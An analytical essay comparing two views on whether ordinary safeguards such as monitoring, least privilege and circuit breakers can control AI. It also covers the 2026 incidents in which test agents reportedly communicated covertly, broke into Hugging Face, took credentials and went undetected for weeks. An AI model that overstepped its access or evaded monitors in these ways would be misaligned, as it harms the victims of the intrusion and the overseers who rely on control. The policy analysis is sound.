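Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that there is any useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They argue that human intelligence is special because people can use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own. But AI agents now use tools and direct other agents, so this ability separates people from machines less clearly than before.

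The best-supported claim is that AI can surpass people at a task and still lack power. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to study power rather than intelligence because technology has changed the world by increasing people's ability to alter their environment. Liang's bot can predict the price of oil but can't buy a barrel unless somebody gives it an account and money. The Riemann proof is impressive but gives Claude no new control over anything.

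Persuasion is an exception, because a persuasive enough system might talk people into giving it power they had meant to withhold. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems with bad objectives could influence the people who audit them. Their results are only a rough guide to that risk, because participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. An auditor would know, and could take as long as she liked to check each claim.

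## Whether ordinary safeguards are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control with the kinds of safeguards that protect banks and power stations, even if nobody learns how to give AI the right goals. In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies got into outside computer systems without permission. Known safeguards would probably have prevented the worst of these incidents, but some of the world's best-equipped AI developers had failed to apply them. Narayanan and Kapoor had written a year earlier that control did not seem particularly hard, but they now describe it as an unsolved problem.

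Readers can accept the economic half of the normal technology thesis and reject the claim that ordinary safeguards are enough, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says. The arguments for the two barely overlap. The economic half depends on organisations changing slowly, but a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital doesn't have to wait for the hospital to reorganise, so slow adoption offers little protection.

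### Control without alignment

Alignment means training AI to behave in line with people's values and expectations. Control means limiting what an AI system can do and catching it when it misbehaves, regardless of how its training turned out. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists control methods that engineers already use elsewhere, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, least privilege and formal verification.

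Ordinary safeguards can restrict an AI agent even if nobody knows what it is trying to do. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. Under least privilege, the agent can use one account and nothing else. A separate program monitors the payments for anything unusual, and a circuit breaker stops them all if the day's total passes a limit. If the monitor fails, a fail-safe keeps the money where it is. Auditors test the agent before it starts and inspect its records afterwards. For the most important rules, engineers might use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software cannot break them.

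Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because approval easily becomes a formality. They also argued in a March 2024 essay, "AI safety is not a model property", that most defences against misuse belong where people use AI. A model asked to write a polite email from a bank to its customers can't tell whether the bank or a fraudster is asking, but an email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead. Developers could give the model enough personal information to judge the user's intentions, but that would violate the principle of least privilege and create a new target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in alignment, which makes chatbots less offensive and deters casual wrongdoers.

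This is a good argument about human misuse, since a fraudster can hide the context from a model. It applies less to agents that cause harm on their own, because an agent that breaks into a computer to finish its task often has all the context it needs to identify the action as harmful.

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human ability, because it buys time. Scott Alexander and his co-authors doubt that it would work against much more capable AI. They borrow computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will stop ordinary criminals but not the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also try to make sure their own staff are loyal, which is closer to alignment.

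Restricting an agent also means giving up more as the agent becomes more useful. A spending limit of $1,000 a day prevents an agent from doing much damage, but also from paying for a new factory. Companies will want to raise the limit as they come to trust the agent, but a long record of good behaviour on small payments is only weak evidence of how it will handle large ones.

### Accidents and arms races

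Narayanan and Kapoor expect customers and regulators to punish companies for accidents. They cite self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. They compare AI accidents to accidents at nuclear power stations, which had local effects and provoked a backlash that held the industry back. They also argue that an AI system that took commands too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones.

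The AI 2027 team cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, in reply. In July 2025, after an untested update with instructions to avoid political correctness, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to using it. Grok's posts did far less harm than a car crash, so X had less reason to be careful than a car company. But the case shows that a large company can skip basic tests and keep its customers.

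Narayanan and Kapoor use "arms race" to mean competitors deploying ever more powerful AI without adequate oversight. They think such races may happen in particular industries, and that each industry's regulators should deal with them. They worry less about a race to develop better models, and had seen no rush in the United States or China to adopt AI haphazardly.

"AI as Normal Technology" does not analyze military AI. AI Futures Project objects that the military is central to any arms race between countries. American forces depend on models from civilian companies, so a government that fears falling behind may hesitate to restrict those companies at all. This objection seems right, and the omission leaves a large gap in the paper's argument that ordinary safeguards are enough.

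### Misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor assess the risk of misuse by asking whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They are fairly optimistic about cybersecurity. Automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. They also point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as well as information, to make a biological weapon, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials without restricting AI.

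The record in cybersecurity is less comforting than the outcome suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the early internet let 15-year-olds bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. The comparison is also weaker for biology, because nobody can vaccinate a population as fast as a software company can send a fix to millions of computers.

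"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals of its own with disastrous results, by far the most speculative of the four risks. By "speculative" the paper means that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade is different, because more research is unlikely to settle it.

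Alexander and his co-authors think this distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Unknown facts could prove decisive for both AI and nuclear war. They also compare Narayanan and Kapoor to people who dismissed Covid-19 in early March 2020 because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions.

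The Covid comparison is a strong objection to doing nothing until a risk is certain, but Narayanan and Kapoor want more research, and want governments to have stronger reasons before restricting anyone. Their position is weaker on detection. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can test for, yet they later agreed with the AI 2027 team that AI systems will often be misaligned in ways that tests miss. So by their own account misalignment isn't speculative, but whether it could lead to a catastrophe is still uncertain.

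### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments first reduce uncertainty, for example by finding out how criminals actually use AI. They also recommend that governments build resilience and reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, nonproliferation makes society less safe. It concentrates power in a few companies and the state, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of AI's harms to come from concentrated power. It also leaves everyone else unprepared. In his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan writes that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". For example, if a cheap new training method gave everyone a dangerous capability, hospitals would face the strongest attacks without having dealt with weaker ones.

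The opposing argument is that resilience depends on learning from harm, and some harms would leave nobody able to learn from them. A bank can improve its checks after losing money to fraud, but a society that permanently lost control of its AI could not try again. AI Futures Project also questions whether spreading AI widely helps governments respond to surprises. For example, governments could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

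A table with invented figures shows how the choice depends on the assumptions. Suppose drastic restriction causes a loss of 20 units whatever happens. If ordinary control fails, the damage is 1,000 units, and restriction prevents half of it.

| Policy | Ordinary control works | Ordinary control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience without drastic restriction | 0 | 1,000 |
| Drastic restriction | 20 | 520 |

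Let p be the chance that ordinary control fails. The expected cost of resilience is 1,000p, and the expected cost of restriction is 20 + 500p. Restriction is therefore better if p is above 4%. In general, it is better if

p > cost of restriction / (damage × share of the damage that restriction prevents)

| Cost of restriction | Share of damage prevented | Restriction is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|
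| 20 | 50% | 4% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% |
| 100 | 10% | 100%, so never |

Two people who agree that p is 10% can thus reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how well restriction works. If restriction made the eventual shock worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, no value of p would justify it. But someone who thinks the damage could be 1,000,000 units, and keeps the first row's other assumptions, should favour restriction if p is above 0.004%.

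Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. They argued in July 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no past cases to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to distrust any single answer from the table. But a government still has to choose, and if it relies on resilience, it is acting as though p were below the threshold.

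The table also supports their aim of reducing uncertainty. When p is 10%, resilience has an expected cost of 100 and restriction 70. A government that could find out in advance which column applied would restrict only when necessary, at an expected cost of 52. But it would have to find out while restriction could still work, and the two camps disagree about whether that would happen.

The table separates policies more sharply than they divide in practice. Screening DNA orders and repairing hospital software, for example, make sense in either column.

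### The case against extraordinary intervention

Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" regulation, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

An intervention is more extraordinary, in their account, the more of these features it has:

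- It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated it.
- It falls on people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They do not rule out such measures but want stronger justification for each feature. A licence that a legislature created after public debate would be less extraordinary than the same licence imposed by executive order.

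The main practical argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is that nonproliferation would delay the spread of dangerous AI capabilities only briefly. Limiting nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy, and was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium. According to the paper, AI has no equally firm bottleneck, and the public can use models at most a few months behind the best ones. To prevent that spread, governments would have to restrict models that anyone can download, and perhaps license every release.

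American governments have overreached before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of one bill would have made it a crime to publish any information about making bombs. Officials also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the encryption rules, and encryption now protects online banking.

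These examples show that governments can misjudge a technology, but the encryption rules did little lasting harm, partly because officials could reverse them. The argument about bottlenecks is also incomplete, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could limit the training of new models more easily than the spread of existing ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chip export controls as a modest measure that does little to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available.

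They ask supporters of restriction where it would end. In July, the AI Futures Project gave a partial answer, a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Spreading power responds to the worry about its concentration, but somebody would still have to enforce the delay for fourteen years.

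Resilience is also hard to enforce, because it requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of schools and hospitals to improve their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is not known for being good at this, and that restriction tempts politicians because a president can do it alone. A government that is bad at coordination might run a licensing system badly too. But Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for resilience on how well it could work, even though they describe governments neglecting it.

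### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had got into some of its internal datasets and obtained several credentials. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own and had been taking part in an internal test.

CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports what two AI safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found in six days with limited records. About 1,200 agents that should not have been able to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own internal networks in a separate incident, but the outside investigators had no data on it. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also reached external networks during tests, apparently on a smaller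 scale. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models.

Many security specialists concluded that the companies had neglected basic precautions. A ZDNET article reposted by SoylentNews cites Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist whose team developed the test OpenAI was using. Her team had designed it to run in isolation, with tight limits on what the agents could reach, but companies could substitute their own arrangements. The article concludes that at least one reasonable precaution would have prevented the attack. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, and that commentators were too ready to believe companies' stories about how powerful their products are.

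Others think societies learn to manage a technology through failures like this. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that went out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The shock of that accident helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks. Within weeks, the American government had funded the first computer emergency response team.

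The term "normal accident" is less reassuring than this comparison, because the sociologist Charles Perrow coined it for accidents that are bound to happen in complex, tightly connected systems, however careful the operators are. Monitoring also failed during the summer's events. Silicon Prairies notes that Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president, was troubled that the agents had operated "undetected for weeks".

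Many people who work on AI safety saw the incident as a failure of alignment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that it was clear evidence that nobody knows how to build such systems safely. On this view, agents will learn to hide their reasoning, and incidents will become more frequent and more damaging as the agents improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered both groups in September with an essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But they reject the idea that companies only need to apply 30-year-old security methods. They write that as agents become more capable, people will be able to control them only with adequate investment.

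They want that investment to go towards research on controlling agents, turning known methods into usable tools, and organisational changes that make companies adopt those tools. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to slow the "move fast and break things" culture of AI development. They call themselves "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace.

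This is a reasonable reading of the Hugging Face incident, but it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier position. The methods may be as simple as they once suggested, but if OpenAI did not apply them, ordinary companies may not either.

The incident also counts against their view that harm comes mostly from deployment, because these agents attacked another company during development. No customer had chosen to use them, and no regulator had to approve the test, so the pressures that are supposed to discourage accidents were largely missing. Liability would supply some of that pressure, but it works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for, so it does least to prevent the catastrophes that worry the other camp.

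OpenAI had not properly tried to control its agents, so the incidents don't show that control must fail against more capable ones. The evidence would be much stronger if a company limited its agents' permissions, monitored them and submitted to outside audits, and still lost control of them. If several years passed without such a case while agents became far more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism would look justified.

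### What both camps support

The two camps had already agreed on a good deal of policy. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini tried but failed to find strong disagreements there about the near future. Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote the first draft of the statement that Asterisk published that November.

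They agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agree that no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine models during and after training. Employees who report dangers and outside researchers who test models need better legal protection.

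Both teams also want governments to hire people who understand AI and to watch for rapid AI progress that a company keeps secret. Secrecy would be dangerous whether or not AI research can speed itself up, because outsiders could not respond to progress they did not know about. Both teams agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it too.

The AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree about how long control will last. The AI 2027 team expects methods other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman, and thinks people might one day hand important decisions to AI they had rigorously shown to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these other methods to remain useful. The disagreement hardly affects policy for present systems. Alexander described Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", since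 both sides want transparency, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and international cooperation.

The summer's incidents strengthen the case for several of these proposals. Outside auditors with regular access might have noticed the agents' messages before Hugging Face noticed the attack, and would not have had to reconstruct events from six days with partial records.

### What governments have done

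By May 2026, governments had not fully followed either policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers, measures that both camps support. On resilience, they cited little more than a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination against cyberattacks.

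The federal government had gone a little further towards restriction by controlling chip exports. It had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited as a worrying example of state control over AI. They treated reports of an executive order on voluntary pre-release testing and of possible licences for AI companies as rumours.

American state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed dozens. AI Futures Project objects that many of these bills barely concern AI and that most of the rest deal with matters such as bias, privacy and child abuse images. In its mid-2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it said no law anywhere addressed catastrophic misalignment. California came closer that September with a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act also requires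 developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Both laws are closer to the joint statement's transparency proposals than to nonproliferation.

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. The AI 2027 team could use such tools to enforce a delay, and Narayanan and Kapoor could use them to respond if the evidence turned against their view.
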